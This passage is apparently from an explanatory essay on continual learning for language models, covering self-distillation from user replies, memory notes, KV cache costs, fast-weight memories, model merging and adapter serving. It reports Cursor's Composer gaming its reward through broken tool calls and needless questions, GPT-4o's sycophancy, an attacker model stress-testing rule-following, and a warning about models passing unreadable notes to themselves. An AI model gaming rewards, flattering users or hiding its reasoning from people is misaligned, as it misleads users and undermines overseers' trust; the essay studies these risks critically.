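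User replies are harder to learn from than expert examples, and computer-generated error messages fall in between. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues let Qwen3-8B attempt programming problems and gave the teacher the resulting errors, such as a division by zero on line 73. The model reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for an improved version of GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. In this experiment, though, the model could still attempt each problem several times.

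Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, whose compilers had selected conversations that seemed to contain feedback. About 6,000 had no second message from the user, so they couldn't be used. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 replies to learn from. Training Qwen3-8B on these raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges its answers against a reference, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Its scores in mathematics, programming, creative writing and general knowledge also rose slightly. Training on unselected conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and programming questions.

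These gains are small, but the experiment was in one respect harder than real deployment, because Qwen was learning from complaints about answers written by older OpenAI models rather than its own. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers halved a smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval win rate, from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Self-distillation raised it to 46.1 per cent, because it can use a complaint to make a bad answer less likely, whereas fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat any answer it is trained on.

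The same researchers used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to a single customer. Another language model played a user who liked concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the user's preferences reversed, the model changed its answers to match. In a longer run, the model learned three compatible preferences, introduced one after another, without losing the earlier ones.

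### Deciding what a conversation teaches

A single user reply can contain several requests that a model should learn from differently. Suppose a user corrects a fact, repeats that the answer had to be short, asks for an analogy with a kitchen, and then requests a poem about something else. The model should get the fact right for all users from then on, but it should not start using kitchen analogies in every explanation.

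*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model splits each user's reply to an answer into parts and sorts them into three groups. The first group contains requirements that any good answer to the original request would have to meet, and one adapter learns these through self-distillation. The second contains optional refinements, such as an analogy. Another adapter learns when these suit a particular request, and leaves the answer alone when they don't. The third contains parts that offer no reliable lesson, which the model discards. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B put only 19 per cent of the parts in the first group and 43 per cent in the second, and discarded the rest. If that is roughly right, most of what users write after an answer should not change how the model answers everyone else.

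On MemoryBench, a test that uses simulated feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies reached only 49.6. The gains from real conversations were smaller, probably because the feedback was less useful. Li and colleagues had another model rate the feedback for relevance, diagnosis of a problem, specificity and practical use. Feedback met all four conditions for 97 per cent of tasks in the simulated data, compared with 50 per cent in the real conversations. Simulated users give unusually useful feedback, so the personalisation results above probably overstate the method's benefit too.

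A long session raises a similar problem, since most of what happened in it is not worth remembering. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two simple puzzle games without explaining the rules. After playing, a model wrote down general lessons about the rules and how to win. The researchers gave these lessons to the teacher, distilled the teacher's behaviour into the model's weights, and had the improved model play again. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model won 7.5 per cent of games at first and 21.4 per cent after one round. When the researchers gave the teacher raw records of play instead of lessons, the model won only 7.8 per cent.

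Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own play. In the other game, Frozen Lake, the score of a model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent after it learned its own lessons, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a model more than twice its size. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's advice relied on abilities that the smaller one lacked. Although the games were tiny (Frozen Lake had nine squares), training used at least 1,280 samples of play per round.

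SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), goes further by training a model to write good training data for itself. The model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. Software trains an adapter on these notes, then has the model answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing notes that lead to more correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the passages alone raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Training with the model's own notes raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's notes raised accuracy to 47.0 per cent, slightly more than notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 did. But the researchers needed test questions to identify good notes, and ordinary work doesn't come with any. The model also forgot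 earlier passages as it learned later ones.

### How much a model can learn from a little experience

Fallah and colleagues came closer to the conditions of deployment by giving the model each situation only once. In their experiment, an attacking model tried to get Qwen3-8B to break a set of rules, and changed its approach as the defence improved. Their system, CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), stored each conversation and reused it in repeated updates to an adapter while the model went on to new conversations. After 100 scenarios, the version with self-distillation followed the rules in 75.2 per cent of cases, up from 27.2 per cent. Putting earlier examples in the context window instead did not improve the rate, which was 24.1 per cent.

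Reusing old conversations was essential, but the longer the system keeps a conversation, the less it resembles what the current model would write. Reinforcement learning with simple scores became unstable when the system kept conversations for more than about 25 updates, whereas self-distillation remained stable at 50. Learning from only a hundred scenarios is impressive, but they all taught much the same lesson, to stick to the rules under pressure, and an automatic checker supplied the rewards.

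Patel regards this problem of sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example, as closely tied to continual learning. A person can learn from one conversation that the finance department rejects invoices without a purchase order. A model can do the same in its context window, but a single training update will barely shift its weights, and repeating the update many times risks disrupting other things it has learned. The personalisation experiment is consistent with his view because Qwen could already write concisely. Training only had to make it more likely to do so, which takes far less evidence than teaching it how an unfamiliar company works.

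Self-distillation helps because it extracts a correction for every token instead of one score for the whole session. Patel also suggests a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, in which a model would build a simulation of the work it has seen and practise in it. The game-playing system EfficientZero does something similar. It plays dozens of imagined moves for each real one, so it can probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game. Patel concedes that a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game. Errors in the simulation would also become errors in the training.

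### What companies have put into use

Cursor's Tab model gets around the shortage of examples by learning one thing from everybody. It shows a programmer a suggested edit only if it is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turns the programmer's response into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

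0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent.

The method needs suggestions from the current model, and every update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Cursor therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, taking one and a half to two hours to release each version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If programmers did similar work in both periods, they accepted almost exactly the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the gain apparently came from making fewer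 unwelcome suggestions, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model learned to write better code.

Conditions for this kind of learning are nearly ideal. Each suggestion is short, the programmer accepts or rejects it immediately, and hundreds of millions of requests a day make up for how little the model learns from each one. As of June 2026, Patel had not seen any released model learn different things for different users in this way.

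*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, which can make many changes to a project in response to one request. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the company released a new version every five hours, the agent's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These improvements are much smaller than Tab's, though the measures differ. Cursor also still uses simulated practice. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the later Composer 2.5 as building on the open model Kimi 2.5, with more training on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the agent.

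### When users reward the wrong thing

Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. According to daily.dev, it learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Engineers can spot a broken tool call, but it is harder to notice when users prefer something that is bad for them.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed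 that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other test results were good. This was an ordinary batch update, which people had days or weeks to review. They would have much less time to review a model that changes every few hours.

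Self-distillation does not need ratings, but it has the same problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model towards whatever the user wants from an answer, even if unstated. If a user objects to being contradicted, the teacher that has seen the reply will contradict less, and the student will learn to do the same. The researchers acknowledge that repeated feedback could reward misleading answers in this way, even if nobody is trying to corrupt the model. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to govern how it interprets feedback, for example that it should not give up a correct answer just because the user dislikes it. This would guard only against faults the developer had foreseen, and OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not include one for sycophancy.

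## Keeping experience outside the main weights

A developer can avoid many of these risks by leaving a model's weights unchanged and storing what it learns elsewhere, such as in written notes. People can read, correct, or delete a note, which they can't do with a small change spread over billions of weights. But the model has to find the note and apply it afresh every time.

### Notes, retrieval and rewritten prompts

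Saved user preferences and summaries of long sessions are the simplest forms of such storage. Programming agents such as Claude Code also start each session by reading a file of standing instructions, which might say that the project's tests must pass before any change is accepted.

A large collection of notes won't fit in the context window, so software has to select from it. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, a search tool finds the passages that best match a request and adds only those to the context. Transformer points out that ChatGPT and Gemini work this way when they search the web.

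Models also differ in how sensibly they use their notes. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, repeatedly bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. The essay predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough, because newer models handle notes better.

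Software can also rewrite a model's instructions based on experience. GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, runs a model on a few tasks, then has a model read the transcripts, including error messages, and propose a better prompt. It keeps several candidate prompts, each the best on some of the tasks, even if their average scores are mediocre. Agrawal and colleagues report that such prompts can beat reinforcement learning.

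Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), also from 2025, builds a playbook instead. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the result, and adds them to the playbook as short separate entries. ACE keeps the entries separate because a model that rewrites its whole playbook tends to shorten it. In one test of an older method, a single rewrite cut about 18,000 tokens of advice to 122, and accuracy fell below what the model achieved with no advice.

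### One agent learns a rule

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests how much an agent with frozen weights gains from writing notes about its own work. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and test software.

The agent works for a simulated bank. It talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change the bank's records. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. It has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents.

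Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and asks for a new one. The agent reads some policies, orders the card and ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the correct result and marks the attempt as failed, because the agent should have frozen the old card first. In one version of the experiment the agent learns only that it failed, while in another it also sees the actions it should have taken.

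The agent now gets one more turn to write a single rule. It can see the correction, so it might write that when a customer reports a stolen card, it should freeze the card before ordering a replacement. It also writes the question a future agent would probably ask in that situation, and the memory system uses this question to find the rule. When another customer loses a card, the agent searches its memory before acting, finds the rule and freezes the card.

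The design includes some protection against bad notes. The agent can't store anything until the conversation ends, so a confident mistake partway through doesn't become a rule. An agent told only that it failed may record what to avoid, but not what to do instead, since it doesn't know. Agents also rate the notes they retrieve, and the system ranks later search results partly by these ratings.

Tablan and colleagues gave each agent 97 tasks, four times each. The memory started empty, and the agent without it could still search all the policy documents.

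| Model | No memory | Memory, verdicts only | Memory, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates are averages over all four attempts, including the first, when the agent had no note about the task. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48. The notes also helped when the other model read them. Even the one-bit verdict helped Mistral Large somewhat, which is encouraging because a verdict is the easiest feedback to get from real work.

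The agent may merely have stored the answers, since it saw the same 97 tasks four times and received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer phrased things differently each time and that the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. But their results suggest that it learned little about banking in general. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so it reached the later tasks with dozens of lessons from earlier ones. Yet its success rate on first attempts was no better than that of the agent without memory. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule. A real bank's requests presumably overlap more, though how much more is unknown. Its feedback would also arrive late or turn out to be wrong, whereas here it was always correct.

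The bank tasks also show that having the right text is not enough. In an earlier test on the same tasks, researchers put the relevant policy documents into the context window, and the best models still succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time.

### The cost of a long context

A search can miss the right note, and a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Keeping the full record in the context window would be simpler, but it takes a lot of memory.

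A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. The model stores these lists in what engineers call the KV cache, because computing them again for every new word would be far too slow. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives the sum for Llama 3.1 70B:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

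The first 2 counts the key and the value, 80 is the number of layers, 8 is the number of keys in each layer, 128 is the number of values in each key, and the last 2 is the number of bytes each value takes up. The product is the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel uses to compare the context window with the weights. A million tokens in a single user's session would therefore need about 328 GB, slightly more than four 80 GB accelerators can hold, and the model's weights take up another 140 GB.

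Long contexts also slow the model down, because the chip has to read the cache to produce each new token and because large caches leave room for fewer users at once. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025), a post from a group at Stanford, describes a single H100 accelerator serving many users. When their contexts grew to 128,000 tokens, its total output fell by a factor of 77, to about 130 tokens per second. The post lists the cache for a context of that length as 84 GB with a 70-billion-weight Llama. Lockwood's *KV cache offload cost model* gives about 42 GB, which agrees with MinIO's formula. The higher figure would be correct if each number in the cache took up four bytes.

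Engineers have reduced these costs a good deal. Alderson's *A brief history of KV cache compression developments* reports that letting groups of attention heads share their keys and values cut the cache by a factor of eight, with little loss of quality. The 320 kilobytes already include this saving. In other models, some layers look back only a fixed distance, so their part of the cache stops growing. A company can also move a cache to ordinary storage overnight and load it again in the morning, which Lockwood finds is always cheaper than recomputing it. But the cache must return to the accelerator's fast memory before the model can use it.

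Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* calculates how much experience would fit in a model's context if an agent recorded its screen. At two images a second and 250 tokens an image, the agent would use 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens would last about half an hour and ten billion would last nearly eight months of continuous recording. Text alone takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads about 30,000 tokens in a working day and thinks another 60,000, or roughly 35 million a year. At 320 kilobytes a token, that year would need about 11 terabytes, which is most of the memory in a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and more than most employers would set aside for each employee.

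Epoch AI also reported that context windows were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows that could hold a year of text would soon have been ordinary, but the pace doesn't seem to have lasted. In January 2026, Transformer reported that several leading models still had windows of one to two million tokens, no larger than Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 2024. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take ten million tokens, but decided against releasing it because of the cost.

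Models also don't use long contexts as well as short ones. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, models have lost track of the task and lost large sums of money well before their context windows were full. In long conversations, models can give too much weight to their earlier mistakes, so users find it easier to start a new conversation.

### Compressing experience into small trained states

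The cache contains an entry for every token, even commas. Hazy Research proposes training a much smaller cache, called a cartridge, that has nearly the same effect on the model as the full document.

To make a cartridge, the model first generates many questions and answers about the document. Training then adjusts the numbers in the small cache so that the model's next-token probabilities with only the cache are as close as possible to its probabilities with the whole document in context. This is self-distillation again, except that training changes the cache instead of the model's weights. The questions matter because a cache trained only to predict the document's text is worse at answering users' questions about it. In Hazy Research's tests, cartridges worked about as well as the full documents and took up about 39 times less memory, which would shrink a 42 GB cache to about 1 GB.

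Aubakirova and Bornstein write in *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026) that a model with 8 billion weights and a suitable module of this kind can match one with 109 billion weights on particular tasks. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and wrote the article partly to encourage start-ups in the field. Whether a cartridge is worth the cost of training depends on how often people reuse it. A company whose staff ask thousands of questions about the same handbook would soon recover that cost, but a cartridge for a record that changes every hour would need constant retraining.

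Test-time training goes further and changes some of the model's weights while it reads. It needs no feedback from a user, because the model learns by predicting the next token of the text, as in pretraining. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion weights that could look back only a short distance. The model benefited from longer texts as much as an ordinary model that could look back at everything, and with 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was far worse at finding a single detail planted in a long text.

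Aubakirova and Bornstein regard losing detail as part of learning. They argue that a filing cabinet with a perfect index has learned nothing, whereas a model that must fit its experience into limited space has to find the patterns in it. Tandon and colleagues' results fit this description rather well, including the drawback that exact details can be lost. Someone who needs the exact wording of a lease clause would be better served by a stored copy of the text.

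### Networks with a part that keeps changing

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research presented in December 2024, has a core that stays frozen in use and a small memory module designed for this kind of learning. The module's weights change as the model processes text. Researchers call these fast weights, and the idea goes back to the 1980s.

For each token x_t, the network computes a key k_t and a value v_t, roughly a label and the content to store under it. The memory M should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is

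ℓ(M; x_t) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

and the memory updates itself in two steps:

S_t = η·S_{t−1} − θ·∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α)·M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the error would change with each of the memory's weights. It is large when the memory's guess is far off, so the researchers treat it as a measure of surprise. θ controls how strongly the memory responds to surprise, η controls how much of the previous change carries over, and α controls how quickly old content fades.

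For example, a memory might have a single weight, currently 2, and receive a key of 1. If the value to store is 10, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 10) = −16. With θ at 0.1, α at 0 and nothing carried over, the weight rises by 1.6 to 3.6. If the value had been 2, which the memory already returns for that key, the gradient would have been zero and the weight would not have changed. If the token after the surprising one is fully predictable and η is 0.5, half of the last change carries over, and the weight rises by another 0.8 to 4.4. Carrying over part of the change is useful because a surprising event often takes several sentences to describe, and most of the words in them are predictable. The network sets η, θ and α for each token, so it can learn to clear its memory when the subject changes.

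The Titans models had at most 760 million weights, and the researchers tested them on texts of more than two million tokens. In these tests the module learned within a single long text. A product would also have to save each user's memory after a session and load it for the next one.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea from two speeds to several. It treats a network as a set of learning problems, each updated at its own rate. HOPE, a model built on Titans to demonstrate the approach, has a chain of memory blocks. One block might update every few hundred tokens and the next every few thousand, while the deepest layers remain mostly fixed. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still contain it. Nested Learning compares this to the brain, where groups of neurons fire together in fast and slow rhythms.

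HOPE has versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. In results summarised on IBM's website, HOPE predicted text better than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, and answered more common-sense questions correctly. HOPE and Titans also did better than some rival designs at finding a specific detail in a long text. The researchers called the approach "a robust foundation" for closing the gap between forgetful language models and the human brain.

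None of these tests measured whether HOPE could learn a job. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without losing older knowledge. HOPE still depends on people to prepare its data. Liu also expects models with several learning systems to be hard to control, because it's difficult to tell which system caused a mistake.

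The roboticist Chris Paxton objected to HOPE's size, describing the larger version as "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, nearly 800 times as many. Tandon and colleagues' model uses a related method and is more than twice the size of HOPE, but it is also tiny by commercial standards. Size is the easier of the two objections to meet, because a company with Google's computing power could train a larger HOPE if the early results seemed to justify it, but someone would still need to prepare its data. Asked how far his results had brought the field, Behrouz said they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

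### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers can do without such designs for now. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's first essay, he calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers work on it whether or not it matters. He argues that larger and better versions of existing systems will behave as if they learned the way people do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that language models could transform the economy without continual learning, but in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he also accepts that the problem remains unsolved.

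In a comment on Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests two ways this could happen. One is that in-context learning becomes good enough. Pretraining on a huge variety of text gave models common sense, and training on a huge variety of tasks might similarly teach them to enter an unfamiliar workplace, take notes and cope. The other is automated retraining. A large group of AI agents could notice that customers need a skill the model lacks, build practice tasks for it, train the model on them and release the improved version. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn faster than a person.

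Only the first of these proposals relies on notes, while the second changes the weights, much like the daily fine-tuning runs in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo admits that this approach wouldn't work for everything. A model couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

Patel answers the first proposal with his saxophone example, which he strengthened in August 2026. He now imagines an infinite line of students, each adding to the previous students' notes, and claims that no text they could write would enable the next one to play well at the first attempt. If the same is true of some office skills, better note-taking won't help with them. The argument applies only to text, though. A cartridge or a Titans memory also sits outside the main weights, but it stores numbers that need not correspond to any sentence. In a comment on Patel's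 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that models might build on in-context learning by passing such numbers to themselves instead of words. People could no longer read the notes if models did this, and Greenblatt warns that it would greatly increase the risk of misaligned behaviour.

Patel bases his objection to automated retraining on a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the reply misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training process for every one would cost more than it saved. He is right about the cost if engineers build these processes. Kokotajlo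 proposes that AI agents build them instead. If the agents could do so cheaply and reliably, that would answer most of Patel's objection, though the laboratory would still have to supply enough labelled slides.

Notes work best for lessons that someone can state in a sentence or two and may need to change later, such as a refund policy, a client's preferences or the reason for a design decision. A fuller summary would have stopped Claude Code from undoing the improvement that Patel had worked out with it.

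Storing experience in the weights works better where experts can't explain how they judge, as when they use texture to distinguish a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan. Aubakirova and Bornstein, who give this example, go too far in saying that no prompt can convey the texture, because a context window can hold images as well as words. A model could look at a hundred labelled scans before judging a new one. But even at Epoch AI's modest figure of 250 tokens an image, these would take up about 8 GB of memory in Llama 70B, and the model would need them in every session. A hospital that reads scans all day would do better to train a model on them once, while a clinic that sees one such case a year might reasonably keep the examples on file and load them when needed.

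The line is harder to place for work that people can put into words, because some failures that look like missing skill come from careless use of notes. In the banking experiment, after Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it failed the same task on the next attempt 35 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

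## Merging, serving and testing a model that keeps changing

Suppose ten thousand copies of a model have each spent a month learning in a different workplace. The developer can keep the copies separate and run ten thousand different models, or it can try to combine what they learned into one model. Either way, its customers are no longer using the model it tested before release.

### Three ways to combine what many copies have learned

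The simplest approach is for the developer to collect everyone's records in one place and train a single model on them, instead of maintaining separate copies. Cursor does this with Composer, and each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions, according to Jackson and colleagues. The company needs large batches because the signal from users is noisy. The approach also requires customers to let their records leave their premises.

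Alternatively, each copy can learn separately, and the developer can then combine their weights. It can average them, or it can use task arithmetic, which means subtracting the original model's weights from each copy's weights and adding all the differences to the original.

The two-weight model shows how merging can fail. Two copies start with weights of (0, 0). One learns task A, which is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and its weights become (1, 1). The other learns task B, which is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0), and its weights become (3, 0). Averaging their weights gives (2, 0.5), which outputs 2.5 on task A and 2 on task B, both wrong. Adding the two changes to the starting weights gives (4, 1), which is worse overall because it outputs 5 and 4. Weights of (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but neither method produces them.

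The remaining approach is distillation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Developers already use a method of this kind, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to combine models they have trained for different subjects. It works like self-distillation, except that on each question the combined model learns from the specialist in that subject.

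In the two-weight model, the first copy would supply the answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1) and the second would supply 3 for (1, 0). Training on both in turn leads to the weights (3, −1), as replay did. But distillation needs suitable questions for every specialist. If the best ones come from the customers' own work, the developer still needs at least some of their records.

### How well merging works

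*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of all three approaches, using five specialists derived from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model that reads images as well as text. The specialists covered science and mathematics; general questions about pictures; documents and charts; locating items on a computer screen; and understanding physical scenes. The scores are averages across these fields, based on 19 benchmarks.

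| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 |
| One model trained on pooled data | 65.9 |
| Equal merge of the five specialists' weights | 67.6 |
| The same merge after a short distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each field | 70.9 |

The merge required no training, yet it recovered most of the specialists' advantage. Training the science specialist had cut its score on screen tasks from 51.3 to 15.9, but the merged model scored 77.0. In science and mathematics, however, the merged model scored 67.5, compared with the specialist's 72.9, and distillation raised its score only to 71.0.

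The table does not prove that pooling data is the worst approach. The pooled model had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas every specialist also had reinforcement learning, and two specialists started from models already trained on several fields. One of these two, the document specialist, averaged 68.4 on its own, slightly more than the merged model.

Merging is harder when the copies have diverged further. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to combine six specialists into a single model after they had gone through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Averaging the weights recovered 24.1 per cent of the specialists' average improvement and left the model slightly worse than its starting point at general reasoning and at business tasks that used tools. The best weight-merging method recovered 42.3 per cent, and the best earlier distillation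 method recovered 79.8 per cent.

Their own recipe recovered 97.0 per cent. It starts from the average, then trains mainly on questions that a specialist gets right and the shared model gets wrong. Every specialist has equal influence, however long its answers are, and a frozen copy of the average is an extra teacher to limit forgetting. A short final stage targets the abilities that still lag. These percentages are shares of a gap of only 3.6 points, though, and the researchers measured four of the six abilities on internal tests that outsiders cannot check.

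Specialists in separate subjects are also easier to combine than copies from thousands of offices, whose lessons overlap and sometimes clash. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested something closer to the office case in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merging up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four open models. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six merging methods, reliably improved on the original models, generally by less than 1 per cent across 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks tested general ability, so they wouldn't show whether a merged model had kept a particular office's procedures.

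No one in these experiments has merged thousands of copies, either. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists, each with 250 billion weights, into one model. Even twelve would not fit on the accelerators together, so the developers kept them in ordinary memory and loaded them one at a time.

### Conflicting lessons and private data

No merging method can satisfy two customers who want different answers to the same question. If one wants the two-weight model to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1) and another wants 4, averaging gives 3, which is wrong for both. The model needs something specific to each customer, such as a note in its context window or a separate adapter. A developer that pools learning therefore has to keep such preferences out of the shared weights.

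Merging also has to keep confidential information out of the shared model. Language models sometimes repeat rare passages from their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. A shared model trained on a law firm's drafts might repeat parts of them to the firm's opponent. Merging weights instead of records reduces what leaves the customer's premises, but the changed weights can still contain the passages. Averaging the weights of thousands of copies would reduce this risk, but it would also weaken rare and useful lessons.

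A developer could choose not to merge. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) predicts thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, with software sending each request to the right one. It argues that a model that handles only insurance claims has much less to forget than a general-purpose model, so it can update more freely. Baseten sells the infrastructure for running such models, so it would benefit if the prediction came true.

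### What it costs to run a private copy

Separate copies are expensive to run because a chip takes much longer to read a weight from memory than to multiply by it. In *Reiner Pope*, an episode of Patel's podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that most current AI chips can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight. (Patel is an investor in Pope's company.) If 300 users share a copy, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them, whereas with a single user it does one multiplication and then sits idle until the next weight arrives.

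Many large models are sparse, which means that they use only some of their weights for each token. Any given weight then serves only a fraction of the users, so the chip needs more of them to stay busy:

users needed at once = 300 × (total weights / weights used per token)

For DeepSeek V3, a large open model from China, Pope puts the ratio at 8, which gives 2,400. Patel uses this figure in his estimate that efficient service requires more than 2,400 sequences at a time. The figure is probably too low, because Pope also says that the model uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. That is a ratio of 19, which would raise the requirement to about 5,700 sequences. Counting the time needed to read each user's KV cache, which the formula leaves out, would raise it further.

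Patel estimates that serving one person with private weights could be at least 100 times less efficient. Pope's figures support this. For a lone request, the chip reads only the 37 billion weights it uses, but does one multiplication with each instead of 300, making it about 300 times less efficient. To fill a batch of 2,400 sequences, a company with 10,000 employees would need almost a quarter of them to be waiting for an answer at any moment, or a smaller number running several agents each. Patel concludes that private weights strongly favour big organisations.

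### How adapters let customers share a server

Adapters avoid most of this penalty because everyone still uses the same base model. If x is the signal entering a layer, W the layer's frozen weight matrix, and A and B a customer's two thin matrices, the output is

y = xW + xAB

*InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server can compute xW for all the requests in a batch together, then compute each customer's xAB separately and add it. With the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix described earlier, the chip would have to read 100 million numbers if a hundred customers each had a private copy, but only 2.6 million if they shared one matrix and each had an adapter of 16,000 numbers.

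Companies already do this on a large scale. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) covers a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. For one widely used base model, the five busiest adapters received over 70 per cent of the requests, enough to justify servers of their own, while each of the others received far less than 1 per cent. Adapters trained on customer data had to stay within certain regions, which limited the company's ability to move work between servers.

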